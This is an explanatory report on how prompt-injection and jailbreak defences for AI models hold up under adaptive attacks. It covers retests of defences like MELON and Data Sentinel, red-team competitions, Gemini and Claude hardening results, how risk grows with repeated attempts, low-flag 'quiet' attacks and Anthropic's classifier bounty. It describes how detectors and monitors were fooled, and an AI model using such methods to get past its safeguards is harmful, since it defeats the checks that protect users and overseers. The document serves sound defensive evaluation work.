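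Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are based on the assumption that a planted instruction works by distracting the model from what the user wants. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Neither helps much if the model treats the planted action as part of the user's request. RPO uses a protective prompt tuned against known and automatically generated attacks, and relies on new attacks resembling those. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with these three defences and those that worked without them.

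The training defences similarly depend on a model recognising new attacks after seeing many others. Their developers prepared the training attacks using rules of thumb and some optimisation. In the image experiments described earlier, adversarial training held up because it generated new attacks against the model throughout training. Training on attacks prepared in advance teaches the model about those attacks, and an adaptive attacker uses different ones.

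Filters depend on hostile text looking hostile. Much of the text that got past them contained nothing obviously harmful when read on its own, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also block routine messages. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four detectors, but it and Protect AI were already too strict. With either in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% when it had no defence.

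Data Sentinel gives a second model the untrusted text along with a trivial task, repeating a secret key. If that model fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as an attack. The designers assumed that any text able to divert the main model would also divert the second one. The trained attacker found text that diverted the main model while the second still repeated the key. The main model then performed the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model.

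MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags any action that occurs in both runs. Its designers counted on the attacker not knowing about the substitute request, which fails Kerckhoffs's test because anyone can learn about it from the paper. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time even without information about the defence, and 95% with full information.

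### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge gave them a user's task and a planted task from AgentDojo, and they wrote the text that the agent would read. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which is more feedback than the author of a web page would normally get. But they did not know which model they were facing or whether it had a defence, so they had less information about the control than an adaptive tester should have.

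The participants defeated every challenge. Nasr and colleagues could compare them directly with the automated search and the fixed attack on 29 scenarios. Counted as one group, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the automated search succeeded in 69% and the fixed attack in none.

This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people made independent attempts and the search had a single run. The search's results varied widely between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Skilled people still found weaknesses that the search missed, but a typical competitor working alone did no better than the search.

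The competition also produced success rates by submission, which are much lower and easy to misread. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. On other models the rate rose when a defence was present, as with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it went from 9.3% to 23.8%. That is weak evidence that PromptGuard helps attackers, because contestants earned more for shorter attacks. Someone who had found a working text had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, and each one that worked counted as another success.

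### What the retest leaves open

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these success rates, because they followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, and the procedures differ. Even among the defences tested on AgentDojo, small differences mean little. With 80 scenarios, the 71% success rate against PIGuard is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and the four-point difference between PromptGuard and Model Armor could easily be due to chance.

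They tested each defence mainly on its own, although companies usually combine several. They say that stacking detectors did not stop their attacks, but the closest they came to measuring a combination was in tests that put an outside defence around MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign alone. Adding Model Armor lowered that to 82%, and adding PIGuard instead lowered it to 64%.

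The attackers had ample computing power, but the search often needed few queries. In scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Closing accounts after a few suspicious messages might stop some of these attacks, but a daily limit of a few hundred messages would not stop most of them.

In the tests against the filters, the search received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. An ordinary user of the chat assistant would see only a block notice, so we can't assume the success rate of over 90% applies to that user without further evidence. It does apply to anyone who can run a copy of the detector.

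### Eight defences for small agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, adapted their attacks by hand to eight prompt-injection defences. They had white-box access to the agent and the defence. For a detector, they added a second goal to the attack's loss, so that the search had to mislead both the agent and the detector. In half of the 100 test cases, the attack instructed the agent to do direct harm, such as making a payment, and in the other half to steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

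Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half the cases. One detector had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it flagged only 1% of the adapted attacks on the first agent and 10% on the second. A filter that looks for improbable strings of text caught 65% of attacks from a general-purpose algorithm, which tends to produce gibberish, but only 1% of attacks from an algorithm that writes more natural text.

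Zhan and colleagues also tested the attacks tuned to each defence against the other defences. In most cases, the most effective attack against a defence was the one designed for it. A fixed test set built from past adaptive attacks would therefore be a weaker test of new controls than of the controls those attacks were designed for.

Their figures don't isolate the effect of adapting the attacks to the defences. On the Llama agent, the original attacks succeeded in 9% of cases without a defence, and the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% with one. The defences can hardly have made the agent that much weaker, so the new attacks must have been much stronger. A fair measure of what a defence contributes would compare the success rates of the best attack on the agent with the defence and the best attack on the agent without it. Zhan and colleagues also didn't measure how the defences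 affected ordinary tasks, or test defences in combination.

### An agent model with a good record

Governments have also run adaptive tests. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had one of the best records on AgentDojo for resisting planted instructions. According to CAISI's *Technical Blog*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed attacks for this model, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

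The teams developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and tested them on a separate subset. Without that separation, testers may tune an attack so closely to a few tasks that its success rate doesn't predict how well it works on others. The attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment in which the victim's agent works.

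CAISI adds that an average over planted tasks can hide the results for the tasks that matter. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate for a single attempt was 57%, and running the malicious program was among the tasks with high success rates. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

### How Google tested Gemini

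The developer of a model can test every new version with the same methods and use the failures for training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a programme at Google DeepMind. The attacker in these tests plants text in an email or calendar entry and tries to make the agent send out private information, such as a passport number, from a conversation the attacker has never seen. The same text therefore has to work across many conversations, and the researchers measured its success on 500 that were not used to develop it. Developing a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than ten dollars.

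Shi and colleagues first developed attacks on the undefended model and tried them on eight defences, then ran the same three attack algorithms again with each defence in place. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. An attacker who can query the defended model can also reuse an old attack, so a properly adaptive attacker should never do worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences remained vulnerable but gave the algorithms a poor signal to follow, much as happens with gradient masking in image classifiers. They recommend running both kinds of attack.

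Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, paired with responses that ignored the planted instruction. The team then tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 gave very different results. The table shows the best success rate each algorithm achieved without any outside defence. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

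| What the attacker sees | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Scores, attack in ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Scores, attack with random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training almost eliminated the attacks that used random tokens, and it clearly helped against the others when the agent was reading email. But the strongest attack on the calendar, which also used the least access, worked nearly as well as before. The lower figures in the other rows therefore show the limits of those attack algorithms rather than what an attacker who can see scores could achieve.

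Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at 18%. Adaptation accounts for only part of the gap between 18% and 94.6%, because 18% is an average over many attacks and 94.6% is the result of the best attack in one setting. This makes little difference to the user, because an attacker will send the best attack.

Adding a warning after the untrusted text, which told the model not to reveal private information, worked much better. It held the strongest calendar attack to a success rate of 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action, and may do worse against longer attacks. It could also stop the agent from sharing private data when the user wants it to. Even 6.2% is a high rate if the attacker can write to many people.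 If an attacker sent the same text to 10,000 users whose conversations resembled those in the test, and there were no other safeguards, about 620 would lose data.

### What has held up so far

The warning is one of the few defences here that kept an adaptive attack's success low, though its own developer ran the test. Designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted data, are stronger candidates for resisting these attacks. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out because the attacks they used were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. For a fair test, they suggest tasks in which the plan has to depend on what the agent reads, which are also the tasks that such designs handle worst.

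Leading models tested without such a design have fared worse. About a year after CAISI's first study, its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. Participants successfully attacked every model at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer.

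### Can anyone compare the results?

A serious criticism of all these tests is that nobody can standardise them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that tests on language models lack the shared norm ball, definition of an error and attack algorithm that made results on images comparable. The best attacks often come from human experts, so a low success rate may mean that the defence is strong or that the experts performed poorly. Developers also update closed models without announcing it, so other researchers cannot repeat an experiment on the same system.

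Two of the four people who made this complaint, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the adaptive retest of the twelve defences. The complaint is compatible with that work because one reliable attack is still enough to refute a claim, whereas ranking defences requires a common scale, which adaptive tests lack. A defence that scores 10% in one laboratory is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 20% in another.

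Testers can still standardise much of what surrounds the attack. For prompt injection, Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goal is often clear and that success can be measured directly, such as by checking whether the agent sent the email. Testers can also make the tasks and code public, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute did with *AgentDojo-Inspect*, its extended version of AgentDojo for research on hijacked agents. Nasr and colleagues ask inventors of defences to release their code and make it easy for others to test the defences by hand.

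A competition exposes many models to the same pool of attackers. In the contest with 13 models, CAISI reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. This supports the ranking somewhat, beyond the number of successful attacks, which depends partly on which models contestants chose to spend time on. The ranking cannot be extended to a model that joins a later contest, because the attackers will have learned more by then.

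Rando and colleagues propose a different remedy for researchers who want to measure scientific progress: study narrower problems with formal limits, like those the norm ball once provided. They acknowledge the objection that the field gave up such limits to study real attackers. A jailbreak confined to a few added words would be easier to compare across laboratories but less like the attacks the chat assistant will face. They therefore ask researchers to say whether a paper is meant to expose a real weakness or to advance understanding, and to judge it by that aim.

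They also doubt that newer models' greater resistance to attack shows progress in the field. They think developers may have reduced the average failure rate while hardly improving the worst case. Gemini 2.5 fits that description on the calendar task, where old attacks had mostly stopped working but the best new one still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On the email task, the best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, which is a real improvement in the worst case anyone found, but not one a user would want to rely on.

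## Experiments that change the attacker's knowledge, feedback or number of attempts

Adaptive tests usually give the attacker more knowledge, more feedback and more attempts at once, so their results don't show how much each advantage helped. To find out, researchers have to keep the control the same and change only one of these advantages. Only a few have done this, mostly on a small scale.

### Knowing how the defence works

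In the retest of MELON described earlier, the search by Nasr and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with it.

The attacker's knowledge therefore reduced the share of scenarios in which MELON held from 24% to 5%, a drop of 19 percentage points. About four fifths of MELON's protection against this search depended on the attacker's ignorance. But MELON failed in most scenarios even without that knowledge, so a company that needed to keep failures below 1% would reject it on either figure.

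The gap comes from one defence and one attack method whose results vary between runs, so it isn't a general measure of how much secrecy helps a defence. MELON also depends on a secret, so publishing its design should help an attacker more than publishing the design of a defence that hides nothing.

### Learning from failed attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains over several rounds. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a defending language model does a job, such as assessing a supplier, and an attacking language model controls part of the text the defender reads. A program checks the defender's output for a specific failure, such as a high security score for the attacker's company. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and can see its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and the results of the program's checks. The defender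 has no memory of earlier rounds.

Three models took both roles, for a total of 945 contests. The table shows the share of contests that the attacker won.

| Defending model | In the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, a limit the researchers had set to save computing power. The main scoring rules give 108 successes in all, but a broader rule that counts forbidden text anywhere in the output gives 152. The rates in the conference abstract by Jain and colleagues, from 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds, are slightly higher than those in the later full text.

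These results combine the effect of more attempts with the effect of learning from them. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, attackers won none in a total of up to 540 attempts, so a test that used only unconnected attempts would have missed the models' weakness.

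The experiment is small, and an attacker without history might still win nearly 10% of the time in a longer test. In two of the 13 wins, the defending model approved code that the attacker had repaired, so it hardly failed. The attackers without history also couldn't see their own earlier attempts, so they may have repeated them. Some of the advantage of having history may therefore come from remembering earlier attempts, which a company can't prevent by hiding its model's replies.

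In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 contests (57%) when the defending model started afresh each round, but only 17 of 54 (31%) when it could remember earlier rounds. Attackers with instructions written for a continuing conversation won even fewer, 8 of 54 (15%). A company whose users can open a new chat at any time can't count on this protection unless it links their attempts in some other way, such as by account.

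Comparisons between single messages and whole conversations are harder to interpret. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% in conversations, but the rate against Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. Cisco used different prompts for the two kinds of test, so the number of messages wasn't the only change. An attacker who is free to open a conversation with the most effective single message would do at least as well as with that message alone, so the fall for Nova Micro must come from the choice of attacks.

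### The attacker's own model

When the attacker is a program, the result depends on which model runs it. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 12.1% and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%, all against the same defenders in the same scenarios. Results varied threefold across attackers and twofold across defenders.

The software around the model also matters. Jain and colleagues held an open competition that required entrants to use the same small model and write the programs that prompted it and managed its memory. Success rates still differed by 23.3 percentage points between the attackers' programs.

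Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, found a similar effect with a jailbreak method that uses a helper model to write the attack. They changed only the helper and kept the same target, Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded on 61% of requests with Vicuna-13B, an older model with little training in refusal, but on only 42% with the far more capable GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-5.2 refused to help with 14% of the requests. An attacker who could pick the best of four helpers for each request would have succeeded on 88%.

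If a red team automates its attacks with a commercial model that refuses some requests, its results may reflect those refusals as well as the control's strength. A criminal can choose a model that never refuses. Testers who can't do the same should at least use several attacking models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct working inputs as the best one alone, although they also had three times as many contests.

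### How risk grows with the number of attempts

If each of k attempts has an independent chance p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a control stops 98% of attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%. An attacker who makes k = 50 independent attempts then has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once.

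Real attempts are not independent, so the formula may underestimate or overestimate the risk. It may underestimate the risk because an attacker who learns from failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, as the contests with and without history showed. It may overestimate the risk because the average chance may conceal large differences between goals. Suppose half of the attacker's goals have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half are impossible. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts the attacker has succeeded on about 43% of the goals, not 64%, and further attempts cannot bring the total above 50%.

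Results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show the second effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong prompt injections succeeded on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
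| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for 10 attempts but much too high for 100. Among the cases that survived the first 10 attempts, the average chance of success over the next 90 was about 0.65% per attempt, because the attacks had already succeeded in the easier cases. Even so, extrapolating from the single-attempt rate of 4.7% gives a much better idea of the risk at 100 attempts than quoting that rate alone.

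Repeating an identical attack raises the success rate less than the formula predicts. In the US government's study of agent hijacking, 25 repeats raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to practically 100%.

Automated attack tools may produce many versions of the same attack without their users noticing. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two attack tools aimed at the same small model. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained copies of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three new attacks. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers think this happened at least partly because the tools tended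 to find one trick and reword it. Both tools had checks to enforce variety, but the checks measured how much the wording differed, and one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters.

If 7,000 attempts all rely on one trick, a control that blocks the trick will block nearly all of them. The tester can report thousands of failed attacks, although the effective number of attempts may be closer to one. To estimate how quickly risk grows with more attempts, testers need to group attempts by technique and report how many different techniques they tried.

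Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had the same independent chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of breaking a model at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever broke one. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but the successes clearly weren't spread evenly.

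### Published results by number of attempts

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is a public record of safety tests on AI models. For prompt injection, it reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks compromises the model. According to iAfrica, this was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and models with openly available weights generally did worse than closed ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the 15 attacks are different from one another.

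Allowing 15 attempts is more informative than allowing one, but the limit is still arbitrary. If attempts were independent, a model with a 2.3% chance of being compromised within 15 attempts would have a 79% chance within 1,000. The true figure is probably lower, given how the results for Opus 4.5 levelled off, but it could be much higher than 2.3%. Gray Swan also draws its attacks from public competitions, so an attacker who studies a particular model may do better than the tracker suggests.

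Other parts of the tracker use a different unit. For requests for help with chemical weapons, Gray Swan gives the chance of a break in one attempt, which was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Over 15 independent attempts, Astra's 1.4% would become 19%, so it does not show a stronger result than Argon's 2.3% on prompt injection.

Gray Swan has commercial interests in this field. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that it sells an automated attacker and software that monitors and blocks a model's actions, and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company also does research with the developers it rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied a large public prompt-injection competition,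 include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes.

A company that sells protection gains when models look vulnerable, and a supplier has reason not to offend its customers. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose model nevertheless came last for prompt injection. None of this is a reason to think the figures are wrong, but it makes independent replication valuable. Replication is difficult while the test items are private.

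Developers publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. A 2026 survey by VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered prompt injection in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing). OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered one setting and used known attacks, while Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models. A customer therefore can't compare attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts across these developers.

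As a rough benchmark, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's figure of about 50% for the success rate of prompt injection when attackers have ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did better, at 33.6%, but not by enough to seriously hinder an attacker with ten attempts.

### The cost of being noticed

Counting attempts treats them all as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that this is wrong for most security systems. A social network doesn't mind if someone uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend the account of someone whose pictures its filter keeps flagging. They propose this measure instead:

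> cost = (all queries × price of a query) + (flagged queries × extra price of being flagged)

A query counts as flagged if the classifier labels it as bad, whether or not it is. The researchers examined existing attacks that use only an image classifier's answers. The classifier flagged at least half of each attack's queries, and 84% for one attack. The attacks' designers had tried to reduce the total number of queries without considering how many would be flagged.

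Debenedetti and colleagues then designed quieter versions of the attacks, which needed 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though usually more queries overall. Counting flagged queries instead of all queries changed which attack was best. OPT had looked inefficient because it needed 9,731 queries, compared with 1,752 for HopSkipJump, but the quiet version of OPT caused fewer flags than HopSkipJump.

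Whether a quiet attack is worthwhile depends on how much each flag costs the attacker. HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries, and 953 of them were flagged. Suppose a quiet version reduces the flags to 600 but needs 280,600 queries in total, which fits the ranges the researchers report for their most extreme attack. If an ordinary query costs 1 unit, the total costs are as follows.

| Extra price of a flag | Ordinary attack | Quiet attack |
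|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,705 | 281,200 |
| 100 | 97,052 | 340,600 |
| 1,000 | 954,752 | 880,600 |
| 10,000 | 9,531,752 | 6,280,600 |

The quiet attack becomes cheaper once a flag costs the attacker about 790 times as much as an ordinary query. That ratio is plausible, since losing an account could easily cost a thousand times as much as uploading one picture.

The quiet version of an attack also needed fewer flagged queries against a commercial detector of adult images. It needed 79 to reach the same typical size of alteration that the ordinary version reached with 172. The alterations were visible but left the content recognisable. The detector's provider does not punish flagged queries, since its customers are supposed to send it such images. If a service closed an account at every tenth flag, the ordinary attacker would need about 18 accounts and the quiet one 8.

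On this measure, a patient person with a few accounts may be a stronger attacker than someone who has a thousand times the computing power but raises an alarm with every second query. The strongest attacker may be someone who can practise unnoticed on their own copy of the classifier, or a similar one, and send only the finished attack to the real service.

The company with the chat assistant should therefore split its budget B into two numbers: the total messages an attacker may send and how many of those may be blocked. Its claim might cover an attacker who sends up to 10,000 messages and has at most 20 blocked, provided the company does close accounts after 20 blocked messages and can recognise someone who opens new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that testers always report both totals, so that readers can weight them to fit their own service.

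### Hosted and open models under the same attacks

Comparing models whose weights are public with models available only through an interface may not show how much access helps an attacker, because the models can also differ in other ways, such as size. Hong and colleagues ran the same 16 jailbreak methods on six hosted models, which they reached only through an interface, and on five small open models, whose weights they had. One of the hosted models, DeepSeek-V3, also has public weights. The average success rate was 26.5% for the hosted models and 36.8% for the small open ones.

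None of the 16 methods used the models' weights, so the attacker had the same access to both groups, and access can't explain the ten-point gap. Hong and colleagues decline to attribute the gap to access alone, because the groups also differ in size, safety training and the provider's protections.

Much of the difference between the hosted models and the small open ones was there before any attack. When the researchers asked the harmful questions directly, the hosted models gave harmful answers 10.3% of the time and the small open ones 36.0%. Attacks can also turn harmful answers into safe ones, in some cases because the model had difficulty understanding the rewritten request.

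| | Hosted models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Safe answers that became harmful | +20.4% | +21.2% |
| Harmful answers that became safe | −4.2% | −20.3% |
| Harmful answers under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

(The second column is off by 0.1 because of rounding.) The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups. Models within a group differed far more than the two groups did, with the hosted models ranging from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 49.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

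In the same study, Hong and colleagues also attacked the five open models with four methods that do use the weights, which is a better test of access.

| Open model | Best method without the weights | Best method with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 71% | 81% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 98% |
| Phi-4-instruct | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 78% |

Someone with the weights can run all 20 methods and keep the best result, so access to the weights raised the best success rate by between 0 and 11 points. Some models left little room for improvement, and Nasr and colleagues note that current methods that follow gradients through language models are unreliable. The comparison also did not include retraining the models to remove their refusals, which is the most powerful use of the weights. The small gain therefore measures only what four existing methods could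 do with the weights, and better methods could do more.

### Should testers have more access than the attacker?

The company could test its output classifier using ordinary accounts, which show only whether it blocked an answer. Or it could give the red team the classifier's scores, design documents or even weights.

Kerckhoffs argued that designs leak, which is one reason to give testers more information. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise AI companies to tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system.

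Attacks also transfer between models, though at widely varying rates, so someone with full access to one model may use it to prepare an attack on another. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that 15% to 50% of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests worked on other models. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks, which worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks in the other direction worked in 6 of 114. A company therefore can't assume that attacks developed on another model will rarely work on its own.

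I think the most persuasive argument for giving a red team scores and design documents is that they save time. Participants in Gray Swan's contest sent 5.7 million messages in twelve days. A red team of ten people, each sending 200 messages a day, would need more than eleven years of working days to match that. Having the scores and documents helps a small team find in a few weeks what many members of the public might find in a year.

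The main objection to such tests is that they can lead a company to reject a control that is good enough in practice. If the company closes accounts quickly and never reveals scores, an attack that needs thousands of scored queries is weak evidence of what its actual users could do. Nasr and colleagues accept that the detectors they defeated are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. A company that discarded its classifier after a white-box test might end up with none, which would make forbidden answers easier for everyone to get.

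More access doesn't guarantee a harder test. In Google's tests of Gemini, the attack that saw only the model's outputs did better than those that saw its scores. A red team that has the weights but uses a poor algorithm can report a low attack success rate that makes the control look stronger than it is.

Testers can meet most of these objections by reporting results for both levels of access and the difference between them. Suppose the red team has a 1% chance of beating the classifier with ordinary accounts and a 60% chance when it also sees the scores. The classifier meets the company's claim about ordinary users, but most of its protection depends on keeping the scores hidden. The company then knows not to sell an interface that returns the scores, and to respond immediately if they leak. If the two figures were 1% and 2%, a leak would matter much less. If they were 76% and 95%, as with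 MELON, the company could reject the control without settling the argument about access.

The difference is meaningful only if the testers change only the attacker's access. Both attacks need the same goals, number of attempts, attacking models and graders, and the testers with more access must also try everything that worked with less access. Otherwise the attack with more access may score lower, as happened with Qwen3-8B, and the company could overestimate the control because the attack was weak.

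When the two results are far apart, the company should choose between them based on the harm and on how well it can enforce its limits. The result with ordinary accounts is enough for a filter against rude language. If the filter is meant to block help with a chemical weapon, where others can copy one person's success, the company should plan around the higher figure until it has evidence that attackers cannot get the extra access or an adequate substitute.

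## Human red teams, bounties and the measured cost of a break

Programs can send far more attacks than human testers can, but people notice openings that nobody designed a program to look for. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues held, contestants succeeded in scenarios where the automated search had failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants found a bug in the software around a classifier, as well as ways to satisfy the grader without getting much harmful help. An automated attack on the classifier alone would probably have missed the bug.

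The strength of a human test depends on how skilled the testers are, how much they can earn, how long they keep trying, what they know about the control, and whether the provider bans them when it catches them. If the testers' accounts are exempt from bans, the test measures the classifier alone rather than the classifier and the bans together.

Developers also need to hear about the breaks that people find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. If they are right, a short list of reported breaks is weak evidence that few exist.

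### Anthropic's bounty

Constitutional Classifiers are a control much like the one on the chat assistant. One classifier checks the user's message, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what content is harmful or harmless. The rules in this test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

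Anthropic ran the test as a bounty programme through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, contractors with experience of attacking language models, and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Each participant tried to get answers to the same ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. Anthropic told them how the system's parts fit together. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their submitted answers had passed and let them try once more. A novice attacker would have less information, because novices usually can't tell whether an answer about chemistry is right.

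An answer passed if a language-model grader, using a list of expected details, gave it at least half the average score of answers from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports participants submitted passed on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' self-reports that the attempt took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Their headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is close to the bottom of that range. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, about $20 per estimated hour.

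The system that survived this test refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so it was not a practical product. Anthropic then trained a cheaper version with far fewer false alarms. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

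The bounty's participants never attacked the lower-overhead version, which also enforced a different set of rules that covered only chemical weapons. The paper's abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% a few lines apart, so readers could easily assume that both figures describe the same system.

Anthropic also held a public challenge in 2025. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that human testing found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* likewise reports one fully successful human attack in over 3,700 hours of testing.

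### How the verdict depends on counting universal jailbreaks

The bounty had zero successes under its requirement that one report answer all ten questions, but the same reports give different results under other standards.

| Standard for success | Reports that met it |
|---|---|
| The easiest question, at half the unguarded model's detail | More than 30 |
| More than six questions, at half the detail | 9 |
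| All ten questions, at half the detail | 0 |
| More than five questions, at the unguarded model's full detail | 0 |

Participants could also combine methods. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions over several reports. This control therefore failed the standard in the example claim for the chat assistant's classifier, which allowed an attacker at most a 1% chance of getting a full answer to even one of ten questions.

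Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter requirement because they have in mind a novice who wants to make a weapon. A novice needs help with many steps and can't check the help they get, so an attack that works on only a few questions may leave the project stuck. They illustrate this with a simple model in which the steps are independent and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the same rate as the best participant.

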